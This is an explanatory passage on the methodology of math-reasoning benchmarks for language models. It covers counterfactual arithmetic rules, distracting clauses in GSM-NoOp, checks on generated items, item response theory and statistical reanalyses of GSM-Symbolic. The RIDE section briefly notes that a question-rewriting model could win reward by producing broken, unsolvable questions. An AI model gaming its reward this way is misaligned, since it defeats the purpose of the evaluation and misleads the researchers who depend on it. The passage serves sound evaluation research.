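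Failure could also mean that a model had not understood the new rule, so Wu and colleagues added a simple comprehension check to each task. In arithmetic, they had models name the next number after a given one. These are GPT-4's results when it reasoned step by step, in percent:

| Task | Usual rule | Changed rule | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers in base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
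| Predict the output of Python code, with list positions counted from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal, with knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100.0 |

The chess result is close to the 50% that guessing would produce. In arithmetic, GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11. Base 16 has six more digits than base 10 and is not obviously easier than base 9 or 11, so familiarity probably matters.

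But GPT-4 had some grasp of the procedure. With 16 worked examples, its accuracy rose from 38.6% to 88.4% in base 9 and reached 99.9% in base 8. Models that did better under the usual rules also tended to do better under the changed ones. Wu and colleagues therefore treat reasoning and reciting as a continuum. They also acknowledge that the two conditions may differ in difficulty, since sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average. They expected that people under time pressure would also do worse with unfamiliar rules, but did not test this.

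*MatheMagic* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) automates this approach. Its generator takes calculations from GSM8K solutions and applies one of nine altered rules. For example, 123 + 10 becomes 138 under a rule that adds 5 to every result, and 1,230 under a rule that makes the plus sign mean multiplication. Other rules reverse digits, swap two digits or change the number base. In the inductive condition, the prompt contains only examples, and the model has to find the rule. In the deductive condition, the prompt also includes the rule.

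With 512 examples, GPT-5 scored 87.2% when it had to find the rule and 96.4% when the prompt stated it. GPT-4o-mini scored 47.2% and 76.9%. A model that ignored the new rule would still score about 20%, because some altered rules leave the usual answer correct. For instance, rotating the digits of 52 by two places gives 52 again. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math, a model specialised in mathematics, scored 20.4% with 64 examples, about what it would get by ignoring the new rule. The general Qwen2.5 model of the same size scored 34.7%.

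O'Brien and colleagues also distinguish between reversion errors, in which a model gives the standard answer, and novel errors, in which it tries to apply a new rule and gets it wrong. As Qwen2.5-72B saw more examples, reversion errors became less common on most tasks and novel errors became more common. Accuracy alone would not show this change from ignoring the rule to misapplying it. Training a smaller model on eight rules clearly improved its performance on the ninth only when the ninth was the simplest rule, which reverses the sign of the result.

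The inductive scores should be read with caution because several rules can fit the same examples. If 2 + 3 gives 10 and 4 + 1 gives 10, the rule could be to add 5 to the result or to double it. A model that doubles would be marked wrong on 4 + 4 if the generator used the other rule. One of the paper's example prompts also contains an error. It swaps the digits 1 and 7 and gives 210 as the result of 10 × 3, but the rule as defined elsewhere also swaps the digits of the result, which makes it 270. Stating the rule removes the ambiguity, so GPT-5's 96.4% on problems with stated rules is the clearest measure of how well it can set aside standard arithmetic.

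### The five small kiwis

The best-known condition edit adds statements that seem relevant but don't change the rules, the calculation or the answer. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) applied this edit to variants of GSM8K problems and called the result GSM-NoOp, after the programming term for an instruction that does nothing.

In the main example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are slightly smaller than average. The problem is to find how many kiwis he has. The smaller kiwis still count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama-3-8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

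All 25 models in the experiment lost accuracy, most of them a great deal. These are six of them, in percent:

| Model | Without the added clause | With it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7 | 54.1 |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9B | 79.1 | 22.3 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models turn statements into operations without understanding them. Training problems seldom contain irrelevant numbers, so a model may learn that each number needs an operation and that "smaller" or "fewer" suggests subtraction. Another published error fits this explanation well. Liam buys school supplies that total $291 at today's prices, and the solver has to find what he pays now. The problem also includes the fact that prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90.

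Other examples are less clear. In one, a customer buys 10 loaves at $9 and 10 muffins at $3, and the question is how much more the loaves cost than the muffins *if* the customer plans to donate 3 loaves and 2 muffins. The intended answer is $90 − $30 = $60, because a donation doesn't change what the food cost. Both o1 models compared only the items kept and answered $39. That is a mistake on a strict reading, but "if" makes the donation a condition of the question, and a reader might reasonably assume it matters to the answer. Similarly, the word "but" in the kiwi problem introduces the small kiwis as an exception.

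Mirzadeh and colleagues gave two models eight solved problems in which the correct solution ignored such a clause. These examples should have helped if the models had only misjudged what the questioner wanted, but Llama-3-8B did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse. This supports the paper's interpretation, although both are small models that may learn little from examples.

*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) later measured how much of the effect comes from the meaning of the clause. It rebuilt the test and paired each misleading clause with a harmless one of similar length that contained the same number. When models reasoned step by step, the harmless clauses lowered accuracy by 5.2 points and the misleading ones by about twice as much. Harmless clauses without a number had no detectable effect. So the added number and the misleading meaning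 both lowered accuracy, but the extra length did not.

Irrelevant details can also mislead reasoning models released later. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that a small Qwen3 reasoning model attended much more to the distracting text in problems it got wrong than in those it got right. This links distraction to error but doesn't show which causes the other. *BanglaMATH* (2025) reports that irrelevant details led Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 to change their solutions to school problems in Bangla.

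### The 2026 audit

A March 2026 rerun of the kiwi experiment gave a different explanation for most of the drop. Mirzadeh and colleagues never released the GSM-NoOp items, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones by adding an irrelevant clause to each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, using the three published examples as a guide. Of these, 945 were usable. GPT-4o (August 2024 version) lost about as much accuracy on them as it had in the original experiment.

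GPT-5.5 then classified the clauses as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant, and put only 117 of the 945 (12.4%) in the first group. On those 117 items, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The use of newer models doesn't explain the smaller loss, because GPT-4o lost accuracy on the full set but not on these items.

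Some of the rejected clauses were clearly faulty. In one, a review had changed three of a basketball player's 3-pointers to 2-pointers. This changes the total score, so the answer key was wrong and a model that adjusted its answer was right. One of the accepted clauses offered a discount for buying 50 or more of an item, in a question about a smaller purchase.

The audit may remove valid items, though. GPT-5.5 also rejected a clause saying that an item had been on sale for €12 the previous month. The clause is much like the one in Liam's problem about last year's prices, which don't affect what he pays now. If an auditing model is misled by the same clauses as the tested models, it will label them ambiguous and remove the items most likely to cause errors, leaving a test that is fair but easy. Human readers could check whether the rejected items are ambiguous by solving them without knowing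 the intended answers.

A second audit, by Claude Opus, kept 36% of the clauses, about 340 items, and the drops were again indistinguishable from zero. The two auditors agreed poorly, with a κ of 0.32, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. If κ refers to the decision to keep or reject a clause, Opus would have kept about 100 of the 117 clauses that GPT-5.5 kept, so the two differed mainly in strictness. That makes the low κ less of a problem, since the result held under both standards. But Opus was judging clauses it had written itself.

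The small number of items also limits the conclusion. With 117 questions and accuracy near 95%, the margin of error is about 4 points either way, and somewhat wider because many questions share a template. The audited results therefore can't rule out a real drop of a few points, but they do rule out one of 32 points like GPT-4o's in 2024. Without the original items, nobody can determine how many were ambiguous. The similar drop on the unaudited clauses suggests that many were, but different faults could produce drops of the same size.

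Xu and colleagues' result for useless information supports the same conclusion. When their prompt warned models about irrelevant details, the larger models mostly ignored those details. A direct test would keep the misleading clause but make the question explicit, for example by asking for the number of Oliver's kiwis "of any size". A model that changes its answer from 185 to 190 had misjudged what the questioner meant. One that still subtracts the five small kiwis is applying an operation that the question rules out.

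## Checking that each generated item is sound

The audit of the kiwi test came more than a year after the original results, by which time those results were well known. Test builders can look for such faults before any model takes the test. It makes sense to run automated checks on every item first, then have people check the smaller number that remain.

### Whether the key and the text agree

The first check is whether the answer key follows from the reasoning graph. A second program, written separately, can recompute the key and reject impossible results, such as a negative number of pencils. This takes little effort and catches most programming errors.

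An answer key can be right for the graph but wrong for the text, so the next check compares the text with the graph. Zhang, Chen and Yang measured this agreement in DARG on a sample of the new GSM8K problems. When a model had checked each text by running code, 92.5% of the problems agreed with their graphs, compared with 37.5% when the model only criticised and revised its own work. Running code produces a number that the model didn't choose, whereas a model that rereads its own text can repeat the misreading that caused the error.

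### How wrong keys imitate a variant gap

If 7.5% of the variants have wrong answer keys, a solver that answers every question correctly will score 92.5% on them. If the seed items' keys are all right, the solver will have a variant gap of 7.5 percentage points even though it made no mistakes. If 62.5% of the variants' keys were wrong, it would score 37.5% on them.

Wrong answer keys can also make accuracy appear to fall as problems become more complex. If a model writes the text and has a 2% chance of making an error in each added step, about 8% of the items with four added steps will be faulty (1 − 0.98^4). A perfect solver would then score about 8 points lower on the longest problems than on the originals.

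DARG's real error rate was probably lower than 7.5%, because the sample came from problems that GPT-4 Turbo had failed. A model nearly always fails a problem whose answer key is wrong, so these problems are over-represented among failures. GPT-4 Turbo failed 59% of the problems at the greatest depth. If 7.5% of those failures had wrong keys, and few of the problems it got right did, about 4.4% of all problems at that depth had wrong keys. With the smallest increase in numerical size, where it failed 15.4%, the figure would be about 1.2%. A random sample of all accepted items would have measured the rate directly.

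### One answer, or a complete list

Changing a number can turn a problem with one answer into a problem with several. Suppose Mira buys some small boxes of 3 pencils and some large boxes of 5, at least one of each, and gets 30 pencils in total. She must have bought 5 small boxes and 3 large ones. If the total becomes 45, she could have bought 10 small and 3 large, or 5 small and 6 large. If the answer key lists only one of these pairs, a test-taker who gives the other will be marked wrong despite being correct.

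*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) builds the soundness check into its generator. It has 44 types of task, many with several variations. The 29 easy tasks include arithmetic and sorting, the 5 medium ones are number sequences, and the 10 hard ones include Sudoku, Boolean logic and the Tower of Hanoi. For puzzles with constraints, a solver program searches for every valid solution. The generator discards any puzzle that has none, and if a puzzle has several, the answer key includes them all.

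In the N-Queens puzzle, for example, the solver places N queens on an N × N chessboard so that none attacks another. The 8 × 8 board has 92 solutions, so an answer key that lists only one would exclude 91 correct answers.

Like RePro's proofs, this kind of search covers only the formal puzzle, but BeyondBench avoids word problems, so the text has few ways to differ from the formal version. The guarantee also doesn't cover the program that extracts a model's answer from its response. Nearly every model in BeyondBench, from the tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B to GPT-5, followed the required format in exactly 92.00% of its answers to the medium tasks. Such different models are unlikely to agree to two decimal places by chance, so the items or the format check probably caused the other 8%.

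### Fitting items to the output limit

An item can have a provably correct answer that a model cannot write within its output limit. BeyondBench estimates the length of the prompt and the solution and adds a reserve of 15% of the model's output limit for reasoning. If the total exceeds 85% of the limit, the generator reduces the size of the problem by a fifth, rounds down and tries again.

The estimate for the Tower of Hanoi is 12 tokens per move. A 12-disk puzzle is too long for a model with a limit of 32,000 tokens, since its 4,095 moves take about 49,000. The rule reduces the puzzle to 9 disks, whose 511 moves take about 6,100 tokens. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues treat 8 disks as the safe maximum for such models because the estimate leaves out the reasoning that comes before the answer.

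This check and the search for solutions would have caught both the oversized and the unsolvable puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*. But adjusting puzzle size to each model's limit gives different models different tests, so a fair comparison has to use the smallest limit for all of them.

BeyondBench tested 101 models, the newest from 2025. These are some of its results, in percent:

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
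|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with tools | 97.3 | 81.7 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5, without tools | 88.4 | 61.6 | 50.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.3 | 75.3 | 59.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.8 | 46.5 | 27.2 |

Even with sound items, a comparison is unfair if the models are tested under different conditions. The main ranking uses GPT-5's scores with tools, including code execution, and puts it 12 points ahead of GPT-OSS-120B, the best open model, on the hard tasks. Without tools, GPT-5 is 9 points behind.

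Accuracy also fell sharply on some tasks as the puzzles got larger. Models solved 80% to 90% of 4 × 4 Sudokus but fewer than 10% of 9 × 9 ones. Because the items were checked, wrong answer keys are an unlikely cause, but the drop could still come from small mistakes adding up, as in the Tower of Hanoi.

### Whether a careful person would read it the same way

No solver can tell whether a sentence is clear. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) looked for unclear and mislabelled questions in 15 older benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading models and had people inspect every question that at least one model got wrong. They removed 26 of 300 GSM8K problems as badly written and corrected the answer key for one other.

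One of the bad problems has ten stalls with 20 cows each, and a farmer who divides 40 new cows equally among "the twenty stalls". The question is how many cows are in 8 stalls. With ten stalls, each gets 4 new cows and the answer is 8 × 24 = 192. With twenty, each gets 2 and the answer is 8 × 22 = 176. Every variant would contain the same contradiction. A model that has memorized the published answer will get the seed item right, but for the variants it will have to guess which number of stalls the answer key uses. Builders therefore need to check seed items before altering them.

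Edits can introduce new faults. One question in SVAMP, an early set of variants of simple word problems, states that there are 14 bags and 28 cookies, then asks for the number of bags. The answer key lists 2, the number of cookies per bag, instead of 14. In SQuAD2.0, a reading test, someone made an answerable question unanswerable by changing "is" to "isn't", which produced "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" Vendrow and colleagues found faults in up to 30% of the questions they examined from SQuAD2.0 and two other reading tests.

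Their method misses any faulty question on which all the models agree with the key. Reviewers can estimate how common these are by reading a random sample of the items that every model solved. If they find no faults in 100 such items, the true rate is probably below 3%. They should write down their own answers before seeing the key, because a plausible key can make an ambiguous question seem clear.

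### When a model decides which items stay

Automatic checks often keep an item only if a particular model can solve it. This removes bad items, but it also removes sound ones that the model gets wrong because their wording is unclear. Suppose a generator produces 800 plainly worded items and 200 awkward ones, all with correct keys. If the checking model solves 99% of the plain items and 50% of the awkward ones, 792 plain and 100 awkward items remain, and the share of awkward items falls from 20% to 11%.

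If the checking model then takes the test and repeats its answers, it will score 100%, although it solved only 89.2% of the full set. Another model that solves 95% of the plain items and 60% of the awkward ones would rise only from 88% to about 91%. The two models would then seem about 9 points apart, although they differed by only 1.2 points on the full set.

In DARG, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the problems and was also one of the models tested. Using code in the check probably reduced any advantage this gave the model, since a program can solve problems that the same model gets wrong in prose.

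A checker from the same model family as the writer is also less likely to catch the writer's errors. Suppose 20 of 100 new items are faulty and the checker passes all 80 sound ones. If it catches 90% of the faulty items, 2 of the 82 accepted items are faulty, or about 2%. If it shares half of the writer's errors and so catches only 50%, 10 of the 90 accepted items are faulty, or about 11%.

Keeping only the items that a model fails raises the share of items with wrong answer keys. If 30 of 1,000 items have wrong keys, a model that solves 90% of the 970 sound items will fail 97 of them and be marked wrong on nearly all of the 30. Almost a quarter of the resulting "hard" test would have wrong keys.

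### Whether variants are equally hard

An item can pass all these checks and still be harder than the builder intended. In BeyondBench, difficulty was expected to rise steadily with size, but GPT-OSS solved 78% of the shortest cryptarithms (sums in which letters stand for digits) and 90% of longer ones. Longer words give the solver more constraints to work with, so builders have to measure difficulty rather than infer it from size.

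Educational test developers faced this problem long before language models existed. In automatic item generation, they write a template, have a computer fill it in, and give different variants to different students. If one student has to multiply 3 by 8 and another 37 by 89, their scores aren't comparable. Developers therefore check whether a template's variants are equally hard, usually by trying them on people.

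They analyse such trials with item response theory, which estimates the ability of each test taker and the difficulty of each item on the same scale. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − d)))

where θ is the person's ability and d is the item's difficulty. If the two are equal, the probability is 50%. If ability is 2 units higher, it is 88%. A fuller version, which *Complexity distribution of agent policies* (2013) describes, adds a parameter for how sharply an item separates strong from weak test takers and another for the chance of guessing correctly.

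The model shows how a small change in difficulty can produce very different variant gaps. Suppose a seed item has a difficulty of −2 and its variant −1:

| Solver's ability | Accuracy on seed items | Accuracy on variants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 88% | 7 points |
| −1 | 73% | 50% | 23 points |

Each solver has the same ability on the seed items as on the variants, and neither relies on memory. The weaker solver's gap is three times as large only because it was less likely to answer correctly to begin with. A larger gap for a weaker model is therefore not, by itself, evidence that it relies more on pattern matching.

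To calibrate variants, developers give them to many people along with some shared questions that put all the results on one scale. This is expensive, and *Adaptive Assessment of Visualization Literacy* (2023) cites the many participants needed as one reason why large collections of items are hard to build. Human trials are still possible with machine-written questions. *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (2025) reports a large field study with real students.

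When developers can't calibrate every item, they can treat each item's difficulty as a group average plus a random deviation, as *Bayesian analysis of dynamic item response models in educational testing* (2013) does for test items. They can treat a template's variants as such a group. If a template's average difficulty is −1 and its variants differ from it by at most 0.2, a solver with ability 1 has an 86% to 90% chance on any of them. If they differ by up to 1, the range is 73% to 95%, and scores will depend on which variants a solver gets. Developers can also predict difficulty from features of the item, such as the size of its numbers. *AutoIRT* (2024) uses machine learning for this and tests its predictions on items it was not trained on.

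### Using item response theory to make harder questions

In *RIDE*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 35 language models, instead of students, answer 2,000 difficult math questions, and used the Rasch model to estimate each question's difficulty. They then trained a ranker, a small neural network that reads two questions and estimates which is harder. It scored about 72% on a measure where guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%.

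Qwen3-8B was trained to rewrite questions using the ranker. Half of the reward for each rewrite depended on whether the ranker rated it harder than the original, and half on whether GPT-5-mini judged it correct. If the ranker gives a rewrite an 80% chance of being harder, the reward is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8 if the rewrite is judged correct and 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) − 0.5 × 1 = −0.2 if it is judged incorrect. Without the correctness half, the model could earn rewards by producing broken questions, because no one can solve them.

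GPT-5 judged only 42.5% of the rewriting model's questions correct after training, barely more than the 40% before. Li and colleagues therefore used GPT-5 to remove bad questions and had people check the answers to the rest. Models from the GPT-5 family supplied examples for the rewriting model, rewarded it and filtered its output. GPT-5 then took the test itself, so the filtering may have favoured it. In a separate trial on solutions to math questions, GPT-5-mini rejected about a fifth of the correct ones, which suggests that such a filter also discards good material.

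The final test has rewritten versions of 30 questions from the AIME and 40 from the AMC, an easier competition. Li and colleagues report an average relative drop in accuracy of 21.73%. For the 23 models in their main table, this is about 9 percentage points. GPT-5 solved 28 of the original AIME questions and 26 of the rewritten ones, and it solved all the AMC questions in both versions.

They interpret the drop as poor robustness, but their method rewards rewrites for being harder, so even a sound reasoner should lose some accuracy. To answer this objection, they separately examined rewrites classified as having only surface changes and found that far more answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. This shows a real loss on those rewrites, but doesn't show that they were as hard as the original problems. Two language models classified the rewrites, and the surface group included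 some with new numbers or distracting information.

The ranker also measures difficulty for models rather than people. The estimated difficulties had a correlation of only 0.34 with human-style difficulty ratings of the same questions, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The ranker is useful for finding models' weaknesses, but it can't establish that a rewrite is equally hard for a person.

One rewrite from RIDE's training data shows how several checks can fail at once. In the original problem, someone picks 10 marbles at a time, "with replacement", from a bag of 100, and the task is to find how many picks of 10 give a 95% chance of seeing every marble. The answer key is 76, which is right if each marble goes back before the next is drawn. If all 10 are drawn together and then returned, the answer is 72. The rewrite uses this second reading, so it changes the problem while appearing to clarify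 it. It also raises the required chance to 99%, which sounds harder, but it supplies the approximations to use, so the solver no longer has to find a method. Its answer key of 93 is correct for those approximations.

### An acceptance checklist

A builder can accept a set of items if it meets these conditions:

1. A separately written program gets the same key from each graph, with the item's own values and with a second set.
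2. A solver that sees only the text reaches the key, and people have looked at a sample of the rejected items to see whether they were really faulty.
3. A search finds exactly one answer, or the key lists every answer.
4. A full solution, with room for reasoning, fits within the output limit of every model in the comparison.
5. Two people who haven't seen the key give the same answer to each item in a random sample, including items that every model solved.
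6. Trials show that surface edits are about as hard as their seed items and that variants of one template are about equally hard.
7. The ranking leaves out any model that wrote or filtered the items, or marks its score clearly.
8. The published results include the number of items that each check removed, and count refusals separately from wrong answers.

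## Deciding whether a drop in accuracy is real

A test with sound items can still produce a variant gap by chance. If a model happens to do unusually well on the seed items, its score on the variants will probably be lower even when the variants are no harder. Researchers have to know how large a gap chance could produce before they try to explain one. GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 paper, is a good example because it drew strong conclusions from a set of GSM8K variants, and two other groups then re-examined the numbers.

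### What GSM-Symbolic measured

Mirzadeh and colleagues picked 100 questions at random from the GSM8K test set and turned each into a template. They generated 50 variants from each template and arranged the 5,000 variants in 50 sets of 100, with one variant of every template in each set. A model therefore gets one score on the original questions and 50 scores on the variants.

Automatic checks confirmed that no original values remained in a template, that the original values met the template's conditions, and that they produced the original answer. People read ten variants of each template and, after the test, rechecked every question that fewer than two models had solved.

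The researchers tested 25 models with eight worked examples in the prompt. They also made harder sets by adding clauses. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. An added clause lowers the price to $0.30 after 25 minutes, which makes the total $24. Another gives a 25% discount on bills over $10, which makes it $18. These are the results for six models, in percent:

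| Model | Seed items | Variants | One clause added | Two clauses added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 53.8 | 28.3 |
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 23.3 | 8.9 |

Of the 25 models, 22 scored lower on the variants than on the seed items. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models probably imitate reasoning steps from their training data and are not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

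For the small models, the drops with added clauses are far too large to be luck, and larger than a constant error rate per step would produce. If two clauses doubled the number of steps, Gemma2-9b-it should have scored about 63% (0.791²), but it scored 41.8%. By contrast, o1-preview stayed near 94% and did slightly better on the harder sets than on the plain variants. The dispute is about the smaller drops between the seed items and the plain variants.

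### How far chance alone moves a score

For a score p on n questions, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a score of 87% on 100 seed items, this gives a margin of 6.6 points either way, so Gemma2-9b-it's true accuracy on questions of this kind could be anywhere from about 80% to 94%. Its variant score is much more precise because it is based on 5,000 answers, but the gap between the two scores is no more precise than the seed score.

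Mirzadeh and colleagues found it notable that a model's accuracy varied across the 50 variant sets, with more than 12 points between the best and worst sets for Gemma2-9B. If each answer were the flip of a coin weighted to be right 79.1% of the time, the standard deviation between sets of 100 questions would be √(0.791 × 0.209/100), or 4.1 points. The reported figure for Gemma2-9b-it is 3.0. In 50 draws from a bell curve, the highest and lowest values are typically about 4.5 standard deviations apart, which is 13.5 points when the standard deviation is 3.0. The wide range is therefore expected, and the scores vary less than the coin flips would.

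They vary less because the questions aren't equally hard. A model that always solved 79 of the templates and never solved the other 21 would score 79% on every set. A model that had a 79% chance on every template would vary by 4.1 points. Gemma2-9b-it is in between. For its scores to vary by 3.0 points, its success rate must differ between templates by a standard deviation of about 28 points.

This also suggests a better test of the gap. If the seed items were no easier for the model than their variants, their score would look like that of a 51st set. Their score of 87.0% is 7.9 points, or 2.6 standard deviations, above the average of the other 50, and a difference that large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. Gemma2-9b-it's drop is therefore probably real, but this test doesn't show what caused it.

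In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues reported a significance test that makes the evidence look much stronger than this. They compared the average of the 50 variant scores with the seed score, but ignored the uncertainty in the seed score, which comes from 100 answers. The average has a standard error of only 0.42 points (3.0/√50), so by this test a gap of 7.9 points is nearly 19 standard errors.

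### The critique of 2024

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) reanalysed the published scores. They compared each model's seed score with its variant score using Fisher's exact test, which allows for the uncertainty in both. They counted a difference as significant if one at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time when the model's true accuracy was the same on both. Of the 25 models, three did significantly worse on the variants (Gemma-7b, Phi-2 and Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1), one did significantly better (Llama3-8b), and the other 21 showed no significant difference. The blog of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, published a version of this critique as *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025).

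Two of those four results probably come from mistakes in the original table. In five cases, the table gives a base model and the version trained further to follow instructions exactly the same variant score and the same variation between sets. Gemma-7b and Gemma-7b-it, for example, are both listed at 25.6%, although they scored 50% and 33% on the seed items. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) reports new runs of the models, in which Gemma-7b scored 47.7% on the variants and Gemma-7b-it 22.8%. Gemma-7b's apparent drop shrank to 0.3 points, and Llama3-8b, which had seemed to improve by 13.6 points, got worse by 7.6.

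The 21 results without a significant difference are weak evidence that accuracy didn't change. If a model's accuracy really fell from 85% to 80%, Fisher's test with 100 seed items would detect the drop only about a fifth of the time. The test also doesn't account for each seed item sharing a template with its variants. Gemma2-9b-it's drop isn't significant by Fisher's test, but it is when the seed items count as a 51st set.

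The ICLR post also tested whether models declined as a group. Because related models tend to make similar errors, it used seven models, each from a different family. The two-sided p-value was 0.047 with the largest model of each family and 0.078 with the smallest. The post fairly describes this as weak evidence of a real decline.

Ivanova and colleagues also proposed a cause unrelated to memory, that the variants contain larger numbers. Only one template is printed in full. Its original problem has 62 toys, 14 of them bouncy balls, but the template draws the total from 100 to 500 and the number of balls from 85 to 200, so it can't produce the original problem. The check that the original values met all the conditions evidently didn't cover these ranges.

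To estimate the effect, they measured how often two models made mistakes in plain addition. They predicted that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations in this problem right 82.1% of the time with the published ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original. The 4.5-point difference is close to the model's actual drop of 5.9 points. For Llama-3-8b-instruct, the predicted difference was 0.8 points, and the model's score did not drop.

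The match for Phi-3.5-mini is less convincing than it looks. The model solved 88% of the seed items, which require it to understand the problem as well as calculate, yet arithmetic errors alone were predicted to limit it to 86.6% on a single fairly simple problem. The experiment with plain sums therefore seems to overstate the errors the model makes in written solutions. Mirzadeh and colleagues measured such errors directly by extracting the calculations from Gemma2-9b-it's solutions. It got 98.9% of them right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. With four calculations per problem, that difference would account for about 2 points of the 7.9-point drop in accuracy. On the problems with two added clauses, 97.1% of the calculations were right. Even with eight calculations per problem, calculation errors alone would leave accuracy at 79%, far above the actual 41.8%.

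The two groups also disagreed about why scores varied more on the harder sets. Mirzadeh and colleagues saw this as a sign that pattern matching was becoming more difficult. The critics replied that variation always increases as a score approaches 50%, which is true but explains only part of the increase. For Gemma2-9b-it, the coin-flip formula predicts that the standard deviation will rise from 4.1 points on the plain variants to 4.9 on those with two added clauses, but the reported figures rise from 3.0 to 6.0. For sets of 100 independent questions, the formula gives at most 5.0, whatever the score. The harder sets may have had fewer than 100 questions each. With 50, the formula would give about 7.

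### Whether an ideal reasoner's score would vary

Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that their critics were wrong to treat answers as coin flips, because an ideal reasoner who understands a question will solve it every time. For example, they said, a student who can do grade-school but not high-school mathematics will score 50% every time on a test with ten questions of each kind. They therefore proposed looking at each question separately. If only the names change, a true reasoner should always get the same result on the new version as on the original. Gemma2-9b did not. They also conceded that their results would not be significant under their critics' assumptions.

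A model's chance of success does differ from question to question, as the low variation between sets confirms. Comparing each variant with its own seed item is also better than comparing two overall averages. But a standard of no variation at all is too strict, because occasional slips are enough to fail it. A solver that gets 99% of a template's versions right has only a 60% chance of solving all 51 of them (0.99^51). In the rerun by Długosz and colleagues, the share of templates on which a model was always right or always wrong ranged from 10% for Gemma-7b to 56% for Gemma2-27b-it. These variants had new numbers as well as new names, so even a careful person would normally show some inconsistency.

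The rule for failed questions is even harder to defend. Someone who gets a problem wrong through a slip should usually get the next version right. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving any version of each of 100 templates, and it solves 80 of the seed items. On one new variant of each template, it solves about 64 of those 80 and 16 of the 20 it had failed, so its total is still about 80. Anyone who looked only at the 80 solved seed items would conclude that it had lost a fifth of its ability.

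Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that people vary too, but believe that they vary very little on such simple problems, especially with paper to write on. Neither side tested this. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a related experiment, in which people answered everyday reasoning questions and later had another try at the ones they had got wrong. In one question, Ali faces Chicago and turns right, and people had to say where Chicago is now. Their first and second answers to identical questions were only moderately consistent. But these were quick choices between given answers, and people may be much steadier when they can write out a calculation.

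### The 2026 reanalysis

Długosz and colleagues had something the earlier critics lacked, a separate result for every question. They ran 20 of the 25 models again, leaving out the four from OpenAI and one that they couldn't get to work. They analysed the answers with a mixed model, a type of regression that allows for groups of related observations:

Correct ~ Variant + (1|Id)

"Correct" is whether the model solved a question. "Variant" is 0 for a seed item and 1 for a variant. "(1|Id)" gives every template its own level of difficulty, so the analysis compares a seed item with variants of the same problem. In full, the formula is

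log(P/(1 − P)) = a + b × Variant + u

where P is the probability of a correct answer, a is the average level, u is the adjustment for the template, and b is the effect of being a variant.

The result is easier to read as an odds ratio, e^b, which was 0.23 for Phi-2. If Phi-2's odds of solving a template's seed item are 4 to 1 (80%), its odds of solving a variant are 0.92 to 1 (48%). Its overall accuracy fell less than in this example, from 60.0% to 39.7%, partly because it nearly always solves some templates and nearly always fails others, whichever version it gets.

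To estimate the uncertainty in b, the researchers resampled whole templates. They drew templates at random, allowing repeats, kept each one's seed item and 50 variants together, and fitted the formula again. They did this 2,000 times for each model. Resampling single answers would treat 50 versions of one problem as unrelated problems, which would make the results look more certain than they are.

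The drop was significant for 8 of the 20 models. An earlier version of the analysis used a standard approximation instead of resampling and found significant drops for two more. With 20 tests at the 5% level, about one significant result is likely by chance even if no model really got worse. After a correction for this, only Phi-2's drop remained significant.

Długosz and colleagues go somewhat too far in concluding that the effect is much less common than the original paper implied. In their own results, 19 of the 20 models did worse on the variants, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. With only 100 templates, a real drop of about that size in a single model would often not be statistically significant. But the 19 drops aren't independent evidence, because all the models answered the same 100 seed items. If those items happen to be easier than their variants, every model will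 tend to do worse on the variants. The results are best read as showing a modest general drop, whose cause the test can't establish, and a large drop in Phi-2.

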